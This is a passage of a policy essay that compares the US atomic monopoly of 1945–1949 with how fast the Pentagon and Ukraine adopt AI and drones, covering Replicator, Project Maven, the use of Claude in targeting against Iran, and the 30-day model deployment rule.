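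A much fuller official answer appears in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a secret strategy paper from April 1950. Its drafters took the case for war seriously. Supporters argued that the Soviet Union was already at war with the free world in all but name, and that democracies might never mobilise against it without the shock of open war. The drafters called the second point powerful but gave several reasons to reject the conclusion:

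- Atomic attacks alone would not make the Kremlin capitulate, and its forces could still take most or all of Eurasia.
- The long war that followed would devastate Western Europe.
- Many Americans, and even more people abroad, would find a surprise attack repugnant, so the United States would struggle to build a stable international order even if it won.

They therefore ruled out attacking unless a Soviet attack was on its way or imminent. They also ruled out an ultimatum, writing that the country was "not prepared to threaten the use of our present atomic superiority".

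Scholars disagree about which limits mattered most. Quester argues that a liberal democracy could not have started a war of mass destruction in cold blood. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study in the Pentagon's released files, also attributes the refusal mainly to moral aversion and holds that preventive war was never seriously considered. The historian Marc Trachtenberg thinks it was. His article "A 'Wasting Asset'" examines how American officials responded between 1949 and 1954 to the prospect of losing their nuclear advantage. In later work, discussed in an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable (2012), he argues that the impulse towards preventive war was stronger than many scholars believe.

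*Making Grand Strategy* (Trachtenberg 1999) draws on the earlier article to argue that NSC 68 was more aggressive than its reputation suggests. Its drafters wanted enough military superiority to push Soviet power back without war. Secretary of State Dean Acheson shared that aim, but rearmament took two years to change the military balance. By then Truman was about to leave office, and Acheson had too little time to use the new strength.

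Quester and Trachtenberg partly describe different years. Before 1949 the shortage of bombs and the moral objection both favoured restraint, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. By 1952 the United States had 841 bombs and still did not attack, which supports Quester, although by then the Soviet Union had bombs too. The moral objection also applied more to starting a war than to using the bomb in one. In *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for Public Affairs*, George Allen (1948) warned a colleague that the public might force a reluctant president to use the bomb to save American lives.

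Quester judges that even a successful preventive war would have fallen well short of permanently solving the problem of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union could have rebuilt, and other countries could have started their own programmes. To stop them all, the United States would have needed a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so.

### Misjudging the time left

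An ultimatum had to take effect before the Soviet Union built its own bomb, so anyone planning an ultimatum needed to know how long the monopoly would last. Estimates varied widely. In 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, thought another capable country could catch up in three or four years. Groves spoke of up to 20 years. In October 1946 American intelligence expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 the CIA considered mid-1950 the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable.

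The Soviet test of August 1949 came before the CIA's estimated range began. An official who trusted the agency's central estimate in July 1948 would have thought that the United States had five years left, when it had less than 14 months. The new intelligence agencies gave no warning of the test, as War on the Rocks points out. On 20 September, three weeks after the explosion, a CIA memorandum still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date. According to Wolk's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense* (2000), Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson preferred for a while to believe that a Soviet laboratory had had an accident, even after air samples had confirmed the test.

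Vince Houghton's book *The Nuclear Spies* blames poor organisation for the American failure to predict when the Soviet Union would get the bomb. According to Jackson's summary in *Book Review Roundtable*, Groves had run the wartime effort to track Germany's bomb programme from one office, but nobody centralised the later effort against the Soviet Union in the same way. The forecasters also had to predict the progress of a rival that was copying American work. Soviet spies had obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb followed it closely.

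The forecasts made waiting seem low-risk. If the CIA had predicted a test in 1949, advocates of an ultimatum would have had a stronger argument for acting at once, although the United States would still have had only about 50 bombs to back the threat.

The United States kept its advantage in usable weapons after the first Soviet test ended its monopoly. In June 1950 it had nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could deliver them to Soviet targets, while Soviet bombers could reach America only on one-way missions. NSC 68 warned, however, that Soviet atomic forces could create a disastrous situation by 1954.

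### What the monopoly bought

American officials thought that the bomb protected Western Europe. The National Security Council's paper NSC 30 described it as the main counterweight to Soviet military power and said that Europe could not recover economically without the sense of security it gave. But NSC 68 conceded that Western strength had not led the Kremlin to relax its pressure in general.

The monopoly did not lead to an agreement on atomic weapons. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed atomic energy under international control. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, dismissed it as a "veiled monopoly". According to American Scientist, after the plan failed, nobody in Washington thought further negotiation would be useful.

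The Berlin crisis is the most disputed case. The Soviet Union blocked the land routes to West Berlin in June 1948, and in July the United States sent about 60 B-29s to Britain. The same type of bomber had destroyed Hiroshima, but these aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. The Soviet Union did not shoot down the planes supplying the city, and it lifted the blockade in May 1949. Officials in the Truman and Eisenhower administrations came to believe that this display of resolve had worked.

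American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* is more sceptical, describing the monopoly as a futile strategy. The bomb had not deterred Stalin from starting the Berlin blockade, and the airlift's success could explain on its own why he ended it. The bombers may have made him more careful about attacking the supply planes, but that would have helped the United States keep a position it already held, which is much easier than forcing a rival to give one up.

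Atomic diplomacy did produce a concession from an ally. Britain and the United States had agreed during the war to split the Belgian Congo's uranium ore equally and not to use the bomb without each other's consent. In January 1948 Britain gave up its veto and let the United States take the Congo's ore for two years. Britain also depended on American economic aid, so the monopoly does not fully explain the concession.

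### How a lead in AI could differ

A lead in AI is likely to be much shorter than the American nuclear monopoly if companies copy one another, as Horowitz expects of commercial technology. But the leader would not need years to build a stockpile, because once a model exists, a government can copy it immediately and run as many copies as its computers allow.

A lead in AI is also harder to see. The Soviet test released radioactive debris, which American aircraft detected within days. Finishing a model leaves no comparable trace, and a company can keep it unreleased, so the leader might not notice that its rival had caught up. The rival might not believe in a capability it had not been shown, but a demonstration could help it prepare a defence.

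Finally, a state might be able to use AI without killing large numbers of people. Aschenbrenner has argued that very advanced AI could disable an opponent's forces, perhaps including its nuclear deterrent, through hacking and sabotage. This would weaken the moral objection Quester relies on, though leaders would still have to authorise the operation. It would not remove the difficulty that Harmon's committee identified, because a government can suffer enormous damage and keep fighting. China, which has hundreds of nuclear weapons, would also be a more dangerous opponent for the United States than the Soviet Union was in 1948, when Stalin had no atomic bombs to retaliate with.

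## Drones in the United States and Ukraine

A government can copy an AI model almost at once, but it has to build drones one by one, train people to fly them and work out how units should fight with them. Drones therefore show how long the adoption lag can be when AI has to go into hardware. The United States spent two years on a programme meant to deliver thousands of drones and delivered hundreds, while Ukraine can approve a new type in two weeks.

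### The Replicator programme

On 28 August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defence, announced Replicator, which was to give American forces "multiple thousands" of autonomous drones within 18 to 24 months. The drones had to be "attritable", meaning cheap enough to lose. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), they were meant to offset China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops.

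*Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman, 2026) is an insiders' history of the programme. Hicks wanted a quick success to show that the Pentagon could buy new technology fast, and planned to use the same method on other problems. She chose drones partly because the armed services had resisted them for decades. She had watched the Navy, for example, turn a planned strike drone for aircraft carriers into a refuelling tanker.

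Replicator had no budget of its own. The Senate committee that controls defence spending opposed giving the Pentagon more freedom to start programmes between budgets, so Hicks relied on money from the regular budget process. She put the cost at about $1 billion over two years. Congress then passed the 2024 defence budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025. The Pentagon had to pay for the first drones with money from other accounts where it was spending less than planned.

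The first drones still reached troops in spring 2024, about nine months after the announcement. By November the Pentagon had given contracts to more than 30 companies. When Hicks left office in January 2025, she said the programme was on track.

The Replicator initiative had delivered only hundreds of drones by its August 2025 deadline. T.S. Allen, who ran the programme until early that summer, said that thousands more were on contract and still coming off the assembly line, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025). The exact number is classified (The Washington Times, 2025). Hicks and Sherman write that they cannot say for sure whether industry met the goal on time or, if it didn't, why.

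An advantage in the field depends on the drones that units have, and Replicator missed its target for supplying them. Supporters say that the programme's main achievement was to change how the Pentagon buys weapons. They have some evidence, since it continued under a new president and Congress approved billions of dollars for similar systems in July 2025.

### Why only hundreds arrived

Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, interviewed two officials who had worked on Replicator. Jake Steckler is a former Army aviation officer at GovAI, a research organisation. Both officials told him that bureaucracy was a key cause of the shortfall, and he traces it through several decisions:

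- Because the money came through the armed services, they made the Replicator team use their existing contracts, which were slower than the alternatives.
- A committee of the services chose the drones, and its officers may have lacked technical expertise. Most of the drones delivered were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each and had struggled in Ukraine, where most expendable drones cost less than $1,000.
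- Two separate offices then managed the Switchblade purchase, one for the aircraft and one for its munition.
- Units received the drones without new doctrine or changes in organisation, so they had no guidance on how to use them.

Steckler also blames weak American manufacturing. Asia Times, citing the Wall Street Journal, adds rising costs and software problems.

Hicks had presented Replicator's lack of a separate budget as a way to avoid new bureaucracy, but Steckler says it left the programme dependent on the existing bureaucracy. Hicks and Sherman put more weight on Congress's late budgets, which also hurt Replicator because it had no separate budget. Neither account is conclusive, because Hicks and Sherman are defending their own programme and Steckler relies on two unnamed officials.

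Even the original target was small by Ukrainian standards. If Replicator had spent its whole billion dollars on Switchblades, it would have bought about 10,000. Ukraine uses roughly 9,000 drones a day, though most are much simpler.

The Pentagon has since tried a different method, holding a series of competitions under its Drone Dominance programme. It plans to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years for $1 billion. The U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* reports that the price per drone should fall from $5,000 to $2,300 as orders grow.

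Reorganising the forces is taking longer. In September 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply autonomous systems. Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) reports that the Pentagon aims to establish the command by October 2027, four years after Replicator began, and may need Congress to grant the command some of its powers. Vincent's *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Hegseth was still trying to speed up approvals for weapons that shoot down drones.

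An adoption lag of more than two years is several times longer than the American lead in AI models, so the United States would be ahead in fielding such drones only if Chinese forces were also slow to adopt them. The true lag could be longer, since Replicator mostly bought a weapon that already existed.

### Eight barriers, and what a war would change

Steckler sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups and asks what would happen to each if the United States fought a major war against an equal opponent such as China.

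| Barrier | Example | Expected effect of a major war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones cannot carry the computers that the best models need | More money and talent help, but the hardest problems may remain |
| Cultural inertia | Army aviators treated drones as helpers for helicopters | Persists at first, then gives way |
| Bureaucratic processes | Two offices managed one drone | Speeds up greatly |
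| Political obstacles | Congress blocked the retirement of an old surveillance drone | Among the first to disappear |
| Industrial challenges | American drone makers depend on Chinese batteries and rare earths | Output grows, but the worst shortages remain |
| Testing and evaluation | An unmanned Navy helicopter needed six years of testing after its first flight | Speeds up, though commanders still need a minimum of safety |
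| Integration | Units must learn to share airspace and radio frequencies with drones | Remains difficult |
| Oversight | Commanders must approve the use of force | Some steps speed up, but human approval remains |

Technical barriers limit how much a lead in frontier models can help with drones. The best object-detection models perform about 30 percent worse on the small computers that drones carry than laboratory versions do. Reasoning models are too slow to make decisions in combat. Russian and Ukrainian drones have used the same family of Nvidia processors. A country could therefore have the world's best AI model and no advantage in small drones, though larger aircraft and ships have room for more powerful computers.

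Army aviation shows how culture can waste an early start. In Iraq in 2006, one task force paired Apache helicopters with drones, which its commander says raised its mission success rate from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. From 2014 the Army paired Apaches with the Shadow, an ageing drone that was slow to launch and could not fly in some weather that the helicopters could handle. Units began leaving their Shadows behind when they deployed, but the Army kept the programme until 2025. Steckler, who served in a squadron that the Army honoured partly for its commitment to this pairing, says officers had few ways to report that it was failing.

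Distrust can keep a finished system out of use. In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting the Houthis of Yemen, a warship captain put off installing an AI-based software update because of doubts about using AI in combat. Steckler, who heard this from a defence official, attributes the decision to a lack of doctrine and training. The captain may have been right, since a faulty update could have endangered the ship. The case also complicates Steckler's view that war speeds up adoption, because a commander under attack has a good reason to keep using a system the crew already knows.

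Even a country fighting for its survival has to train people to use new weapons. The United States agreed in May 2023 to let Ukraine have F-16s, proven fighters that had been in service for decades, and Ukrainian pilots began training soon afterwards. The first jets arrived in August 2024, and Ukraine needed several more months to fly them consistently.

Hicks and Sherman cite the mine-resistant vehicles that the Pentagon bought for Iraq and Afghanistan as an example of fast wartime procurement. Steckler points out that troops had urgently requested such vehicles years earlier, and that hundreds of people died because of the delay. Both are right, because the Pentagon bought the vehicles quickly once the secretary of defence took charge, but he did so years into the war. Steckler concludes that what a force has built and practised with before a war will matter much more than what it can improvise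 during one.

### The rule on human judgement

One of the oversight constraints is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it defined an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself once someone has switched it on.

The directive does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve every shot. Developers must pass a demanding review by senior officials or qualify for an exemption, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Cyber weapons are exempt. Breaking Defense reports that Michael Horowitz, who oversaw a revision of the directive in 2023, said it does not prohibit any particular weapon or cover early research.

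Commanders and operators must also be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive does not make clear what level is appropriate or who decides. The vague wording gives the Pentagon room to speed up, but it could also make cautious officers hesitate.

It is hard to tell how much time the senior review adds. The Pentagon would not tell DefenseScoop (2023) whether any particular weapon had gone through it. Pilots told Steckler that in combat they waited about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. Those waits came from the rules of engagement, which commanders can loosen without changing the directive. For now, the poor reliability of fully autonomous drones probably delays their use more than either set of rules does.

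On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline fell on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early November, though it may have issued one without announcing it.

*Defining Autonomy* argues that the new version of the Pentagon's policy should treat the software that selects targets as a weapon in its own right, along with the drone that strikes them. If the Pentagon agreed and applied the senior review to that software, some AI tools that need no new hardware would take longer to reach the field. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favours a more limited update.

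### How LUCAS and Ukraine moved faster

SpektreWorks, an American company with perhaps as few as 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 to build a cheap attack drone called LUCAS. American forces were using it in the war with Iran less than a year later. The contract came through a Pentagon programme set up in 2022 to buy innovative technology quickly. SpektreWorks also had a proven design to start with, because it reverse engineered LUCAS from Iran's Shahed drone.

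LUCAS is therefore an example of a follower catching up. Russia began firing Shaheds at Ukraine in 2022, so the United States took more than three years to use an equivalent in combat. Most of that time passed before it signed the contract, and a fast contract shortens only the last part of the adoption lag. It is also unclear how many drones such a small company can build.

Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years on average to test and approve an unmanned system. It has since cut this to as little as two weeks. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) describes how the wartime system works. Charities raise money for a unit's specific needs within days, and a programme called Brave1 moves civilian technology into combat within weeks. Software developers work close to the units that use their products and send out updates during the fighting.

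The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells an AI guidance module for only $300 per drone. Steckler cites a 2025 estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Nearly all of these drones still need a pilot, and the AI mostly helps them navigate without GPS or keep heading for a chosen target after jamming cuts the radio link.

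This speed means soldiers receive equipment that may not work. One told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." Engineers spend hours making new software run on drones from many different workshops. Units jam their own side's drones, and strikes remain imprecise. Ruzic finds that Russia has also given up reliability for speed, although secrecy hides how often its drones fail.

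The two-week figure covers only approval. Soldiers say a pilot needs about three months of training to be even minimally effective with small drones flown through an onboard camera. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. With trained pilots, it can quickly start using an improved version of a familiar drone, but a weapon that requires different skills would take longer.

Ruzic does not think a country at peace could copy the whole system, because people accept its risks only when their country's survival is at stake. Steckler adds that quick field tests suit cheap, piloted drones much better than complex autonomous ones, whose failures could be more dangerous. Replicator's Switchblade drones show the danger of testing too little, since limited early tests had left them vulnerable to Russian jamming in Ukraine.

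Despite this, the Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74 percent in May 2025. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that congressional auditors later surveyed officials responsible for ten AI weapons and tools, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems after deployment. Ukraine can test less beforehand because its soldiers find faults in combat within days. American forces at peace would get untested equipment without that feedback.

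### How long an advantage lasts

Most advantages in the war in Ukraine disappear quickly. Clark, Crone and Patt write in *The Quick and the Dead* that jamming, communications, flight patterns and payloads change over weeks. Ruzic finds that Russian engineers can detect a new radar signal and field a response to it in weeks. When operators of the Lancet, a Russian attack drone, report that its range is too short or its radio too easy to jam, the manufacturer also responds within weeks.

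Fibre-optic drones gave Russia a longer lead. These drones unwind a thin cable as they fly, so they need no radio link that an enemy could jam. Russia was using them in large numbers by late 2024, and Ukraine was still trying to catch up in spring 2025, so Russia's lead in the field lasted at least several months. In 2026 a Ukrainian fibre-optic drone won the first Drone Dominance competition, scoring 99.3 out of 100.

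Russia's lead in fielding fibre-optic drones came mostly from Ukraine's slowness to adopt them, rather than from better technology. Steckler reports that senior Ukrainians at first resisted the drones because they seemed low-tech, and changed their minds when front-line troops had to adopt them or lose territory.

Russian fibre-optic drones attacked the road that supplied Ukrainian troops in Russia's Kursk region, and in March 2025 Russia retook most of the area those troops held. Russia also had more soldiers there, including North Koreans, so the drones explain only part of the result. Still, a lead of months was long enough to help Russia win back territory, which it kept after Ukraine caught up.

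The best candidate for a larger gain is Ukraine's campaign at sea. Clark and colleagues credit a small Ukrainian force with using sea drones to keep Russia's Black Sea Fleet out of open water and destroy several of its ships in defended ports. The force used data from each attack to keep changing the drones' hulls, payloads and software, so Russia had to keep adjusting its defences. Clark and colleagues conclude that the ability to keep adapting can give a force a lasting advantage even when no single weapon does.

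One campaign is limited evidence for that conclusion. Ukrainian missiles also sank Russian ships, and Turkey closed the straits through which Russia could have sent more warships. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports an estimate that drones cause about 70 percent of Russian casualties on land. Both armies adapt quickly there, and neither has turned an advantage in drones into a decisive victory.

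## New AI models in the Pentagon, from Project Maven to the 30-day rule

Armed forces should be able to adopt a new AI model much faster than a new drone, because software needs no factory. The Pentagon's speed depends mostly on how much it has built and approved before a model arrives. In May 2026 its staff received a new Google model through one service on the same day as the public, but ChatGPT reached that service almost nine months after officials had said it would come soon. Security approval for a single system can take up to 18 months.

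### Maven's long preparation

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to automate the search for objects in surveillance video. Maven relied on computer vision, software that learns to recognise things such as vehicles in images. Sarah Kreps reports in *AI on the Frontline* (2025) that the first tool went from training to live operations in under a year. Google worked on the project but decided not to renew its contract after thousands of employees protested in 2018. Palantir, an American data company, now supplies the Maven Smart System, which officers use to prepare and rank targets.

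Maven later gained frontier models, including Anthropic's Claude. No official has published how long it took to connect Claude, but it must have been a small part of Maven's history, because chatbots of this kind reached the public only in late 2022, when Maven was already five years old. The military could presumably reuse data links, approvals and trained operators it had put in place over those years.

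Steckler cites an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the armed forces. According to the official, the military could process fewer than 100 targets a day before it used computer vision. Computer vision raised that to 1,000, and Claude raised it to 5,000 by streamlining the operators' work. If the official is right, adding a new model to an existing platform increased its output fivefold, in far less time than the platform took to build. But the agency runs part of Maven, and nobody outside the government has checked the figures.

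### Faster targeting in Iran

The largest test so far was Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, used Claude through Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) puts this at more than twice the pace of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. American forces carried out 13,000 strikes over 38 days. Steckler gives 13,000 as the number of targets hit, which is a slightly different measure because one target can take several strikes.

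The campaign averaged about 340 strikes a day, or 7 percent of Maven's claimed capacity of 5,000 targets a day. Something else must have limited the bombing, perhaps the supply of aircraft and munitions or the number of targets worth hitting. Even the first day's 1,000 targets were no more than the official says computer vision could handle without Claude.

The public figures therefore don't show that Claude allowed more strikes than the older software would have. Claude may have let fewer people do the same work or given commanders more targets to choose from, but a count of strikes wouldn't measure either gain.

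Steckler judges that faster targeting in Iran brought no strategic success and did not change how America fights. He compares the number of strikes to the hundreds of thousands of attack sorties over Vietnam, a notoriously poor measure of progress. A bombing campaign can fail for reasons unrelated to its software, so his judgement doesn't show that Maven was useless. But since Iran was not about to field an equivalent system, it does suggest that the time needed to achieve a strategic effect was a bigger obstacle than the length of the American lead. Harmon's committee had reached a similar conclusion in 1949 about bombing Soviet cities.

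A narrower operation may have gone better. Claude reportedly played a role in the American raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. The raid achieved its immediate aim, but it is unclear what Claude did, and it may have contributed little to the result.

### How often the software is right

The latest public test results for Maven date from 2024. In evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts.

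A system that is faster but less accurate can correctly identify many more objects while also making many more mistakes. If these rates held for a full day's work, analysts who looked at 100 objects would get 84 right and 16 wrong, while Maven, looking at 1,000, would get 600 right and 400 wrong. Those errors would not mean 400 mistaken strikes, because the test covered only the identification of objects, and military doctrine requires people to positively identify a target, weigh the likely harm to civilians against the military need, and obtain a legal review before anyone attacks it.

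If each of those checks took one person half an hour, 5,000 targets a day would keep more than 300 people busy on eight-hour shifts. If the staff does not grow with the number of targets, they have to check each one faster. In Gaza, according to an investigation by +972 Magazine that Kane and Chaudhry cite, Israeli reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each person flagged by a system called Lavender. The system flagged some 37,000 people, and officers estimated that it was wrong about 10 percent of the time. The Israeli military disputes parts of this account.

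Maven's recognition may have improved a lot since 2024, because two years is a long time in AI, but the Pentagon has no independent benchmark to check this. Adding Claude doesn't show that accuracy improved either, because the official described a gain only in the speed of the work. Kane and Chaudhry go further and write that nobody, even inside the programme, can say how many of Maven's identifications in Iran were correct. They cannot know what the classified records contain, but nobody has published such a figure.

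Better recognition would not prevent every error, because a new model can be in use within weeks and still work from old data. One American strike hit an Iranian school and killed 156 people, 120 of them children. Kane and Chaudhry report that the evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases rather than a specific mistake by an AI system.

### Whether AI reached combat unusually fast

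Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues that AI has moved from research to combat at unprecedented speed. Laser-guided bombs and the US Navy's first networked systems for managing battles worked years before they became central to operations. With AI, she writes, that delay has shrunk to months. Besides Maven, her examples include Delta, a Ukrainian system that combines data from drones, satellites and sensors. Its developers sent out updates within days while units were fighting. India deployed Akashteer, an AI air-defence system, in 2024 before fully settling the procedures for using it. Soldiers also adopt commercial tools without waiting for permission, as they did with satellite navigation receivers in the 1990s.

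Kreps's comparison makes AI adoption look faster than it was. Maven went from the start of training to first use in under a year, but the adoption lag begins when the capability exists. The deep learning breakthroughs behind modern image recognition date from the early 2010s, about half a decade before Maven's first use. Kreps also compares the first use of AI with the widespread use of laser-guided bombs. The same method would make naval radio look fast, since navies used it in war a decade before the Royal Navy had a global network.

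There is good evidence for a narrower version of her claim, that once the underlying technique works, a government can get one tool to one set of users within months. Kreps does not think this is enough for a lasting advantage, because doctrine and training fall behind. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes misread ambiguous signals under stress and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, although investigators found that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked as designed.

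Plumb and Horowitz (2025), in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, looked at the later stage, when a tool has to spread across the military. Radha Plumb had run the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, and Michael Horowitz had been a senior Pentagon official. Writing in August 2025, they complained that the Pentagon was stuck experimenting, even in areas where AI had been shown to work. Their example of success was a programme to link command centres around the world, which took 18 months to reach a minimum working version and six more to deploy globally. Those two years are quick for the Pentagon but more than three times as long as the average American lead over China.

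They were defending a programme that Plumb's office had led, and they feared that the office's move into the Pentagon's research branch would slow it down. Four months later the same office opened a chatbot service for the entire department, so the move did not always slow work down.

### What the 30-day rule requires

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, set the 30-day target in an AI strategy dated 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). In it, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth wrote that the department could not keep working with models that were months or years old. He told the Chief Digital and AI Office to agree with suppliers on a delivery schedule that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release".

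This is weaker than a rule requiring every new model to be in use within a month. The office has to make fast deployment possible, but Hegseth did not specify which models, which networks or how many users would count. He also made meeting the 30-day deadline a primary criterion for buying future models. That may have more effect than the deadline, because a supplier that cannot deliver on time could lose business.

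Writers often attribute the same rule to National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026. Kane and Chaudhry, for example, write that it requires new models to be deployed within a month. The public text of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) contains no such deadline. Trump told agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay". He gave them 120 days, until 3 October, to change their purchasing so they could quickly adopt models from several suppliers. The only 30-day limit in the text is for reporting exceptions to a separate rule on ending certain contracts. Trump also ordered a classified annex, which could contain a stricter deadline, but Kane and Chaudhry do not mention it.

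If the Pentagon met the 30-day target, it could use much more of a short technical lead. Epoch AI measured an average lead of seven months. With that lead, forces that adopted a model within one month would have it for six months before any Chinese laboratory had an equal one, however quickly the Chinese armed forces adopted models. Forces that needed 12 to 18 months would start using the model five to 11 months after a Chinese laboratory had caught up, and would be ahead only if Chinese forces had not yet adopted an equal one.

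The target also leaves out some of the delay. The 30 days begin at public release, and a company may finish a model months earlier. They end at deployment, which can come long before an officer uses the model in an operation.

### From the same day to 18 months

GenAI.mil, the chatbot service that opened in December 2025, is the best evidence that the Pentagon can deploy AI quickly. It opened 54 days after it was ordered, according to *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026), an essay published by the Washington think tank CNAS. By August 2026 it had 1.7 million users, who had processed more than 11 million documents. Google's Gemini was the first model on the service, and on 19 May 2026 Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash to the public and the Pentagon on the same day. Joshua Marcuse, who wrote the essay, is director of defence strategy at Google's public sector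 business, so he has an interest in presenting the service as a success. The same-day release is still strong evidence, because it beat the 30-day target by a month.

ChatGPT took much longer. Officials said in December 2025 that ChatGPT, Grok and Claude would soon follow Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok arrived on 31 August 2026, while a dispute with Anthropic kept Claude out. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) attributes part of the wait to months of security testing. Google was probably faster because it only had to update a product on an already approved system, while OpenAI had to bring in a new one.

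All three products on GenAI.mil have clearance for sensitive but unclassified data. The Pentagon expects staff to use ChatGPT for planning, policy, logistics and administration, including filling in travel forms. This may save a lot of time, but most of these uses are not operational, and officers choosing targets work with classified data. Hegseth's strategy calls for GenAI.mil to offer the leading models at every level of classification.

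Access to classified networks may also be getting faster. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to use their products on its secret and top-secret networks. Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*, which carries Reuters reporting, says that newer suppliers now get onto those networks in less than three months, down from 18 months or more. These figures come from the companies themselves, and were reported only about two months after the Pentagon began looking for alternatives to Anthropic, so few suppliers can have completed the whole process at the new speed.

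Kane and Chaudhry give a much longer figure, writing that a single security approval, called an authority to operate, can take 12 to 18 months. Reviewers examine a fixed version of the software, which suits a payroll system that rarely changes, but a model that changes every few weeks or months may be obsolete before they finish. One part of the government can also refuse to accept another's approval and repeat the review. Congress has passed laws to allow continuous approval and to make agencies recognise each other's decisions, but in a mid-2026 survey, none of the Pentagon decision-makers who responded reported an approval in under six months.

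The survey and the suppliers' claims can both be true. Leading AI companies had the attention of senior officials who badly wanted their products, while the survey covered ordinary decision-makers across the department. A product may also move faster if it runs inside a cloud service that already has approval. The suppliers' fast figures would then describe the best cases, which an ordinary programme cannot expect to match.

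The slowest results come from projects that try to change how forces work. Hegseth's strategy named seven "pace-setting projects", including new tactics for drone swarms, AI agents that help manage battles, and better simulations. Their first users were to demonstrate them within six months, by about 9 July. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in mid-August that the Pentagon had missed the deadline and had not reported on the projects' progress. Their criticism doesn't apply to GenAI.mil, one of the seven, which was already open. Some demonstrations may have taken place in secret.

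These figures start and stop at different points:

| Time taken | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | Google releases a new version of Gemini | Pentagon staff can use it on GenAI.mil |
| 54 days | Order to create GenAI.mil | The service opens with one supplier |
| Under 3 months | A new supplier seeks access to classified networks | Its product can run on them |
| Almost 9 months | Officials say ChatGPT will come soon | Staff can use it for unclassified work |
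| 12 to 18 months | A system enters security review | It receives authority to operate |
| More than 6 months | Hegseth names the pace-setting projects | First demonstrations, still missing in August 2026 |
| 24 months | Start of the command-centre programme | Global deployment |

The first five measure access and approval, the earliest steps between a model and a result, and none ends with a model in use in a military operation. Among the cases here, only Maven has clearly taken a frontier model all the way to a result, and it had a head start of several years.

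Faster approval will not remove the other shortages that Kane and Chaudhry describe. An engineer may wait most of a year for a security clearance. The Pentagon's own data centres take six to 18 months to gain accreditation, and classified ones can take more than two years. Contracts often leave the Pentagon without the right to train AI on data from its own operations. Marcuse adds that defence demand for computing power far exceeds even optimistic forecasts of what government data centres will supply. Without enough computers to run it, a model is of limited use even if it arrives on the day of its release. Marcuse recommends using commercial data centres, a service Google sells, but his point about scarcity matches Kane and Chaudhry's.

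### The cut to the testing office

New models go through two checks. The security check, for an authority to operate, assesses whether the software endangers the network. Capability evaluation tests whether the software does what its supplier claims, and when it fails. Hegseth's strategy lists both among the "blockers" to remove, and it created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by law.

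Hegseth had already shrunk the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees weapons testing. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over weapons that failed, such as the M16 rifle in Vietnam. Under Hegseth's order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), the office was to keep 30 civilians and 15 military staff and lose its contractors within seven days. Sources disagree on whether this cut its staff by half or by three quarters, and the order does not include the earlier size.

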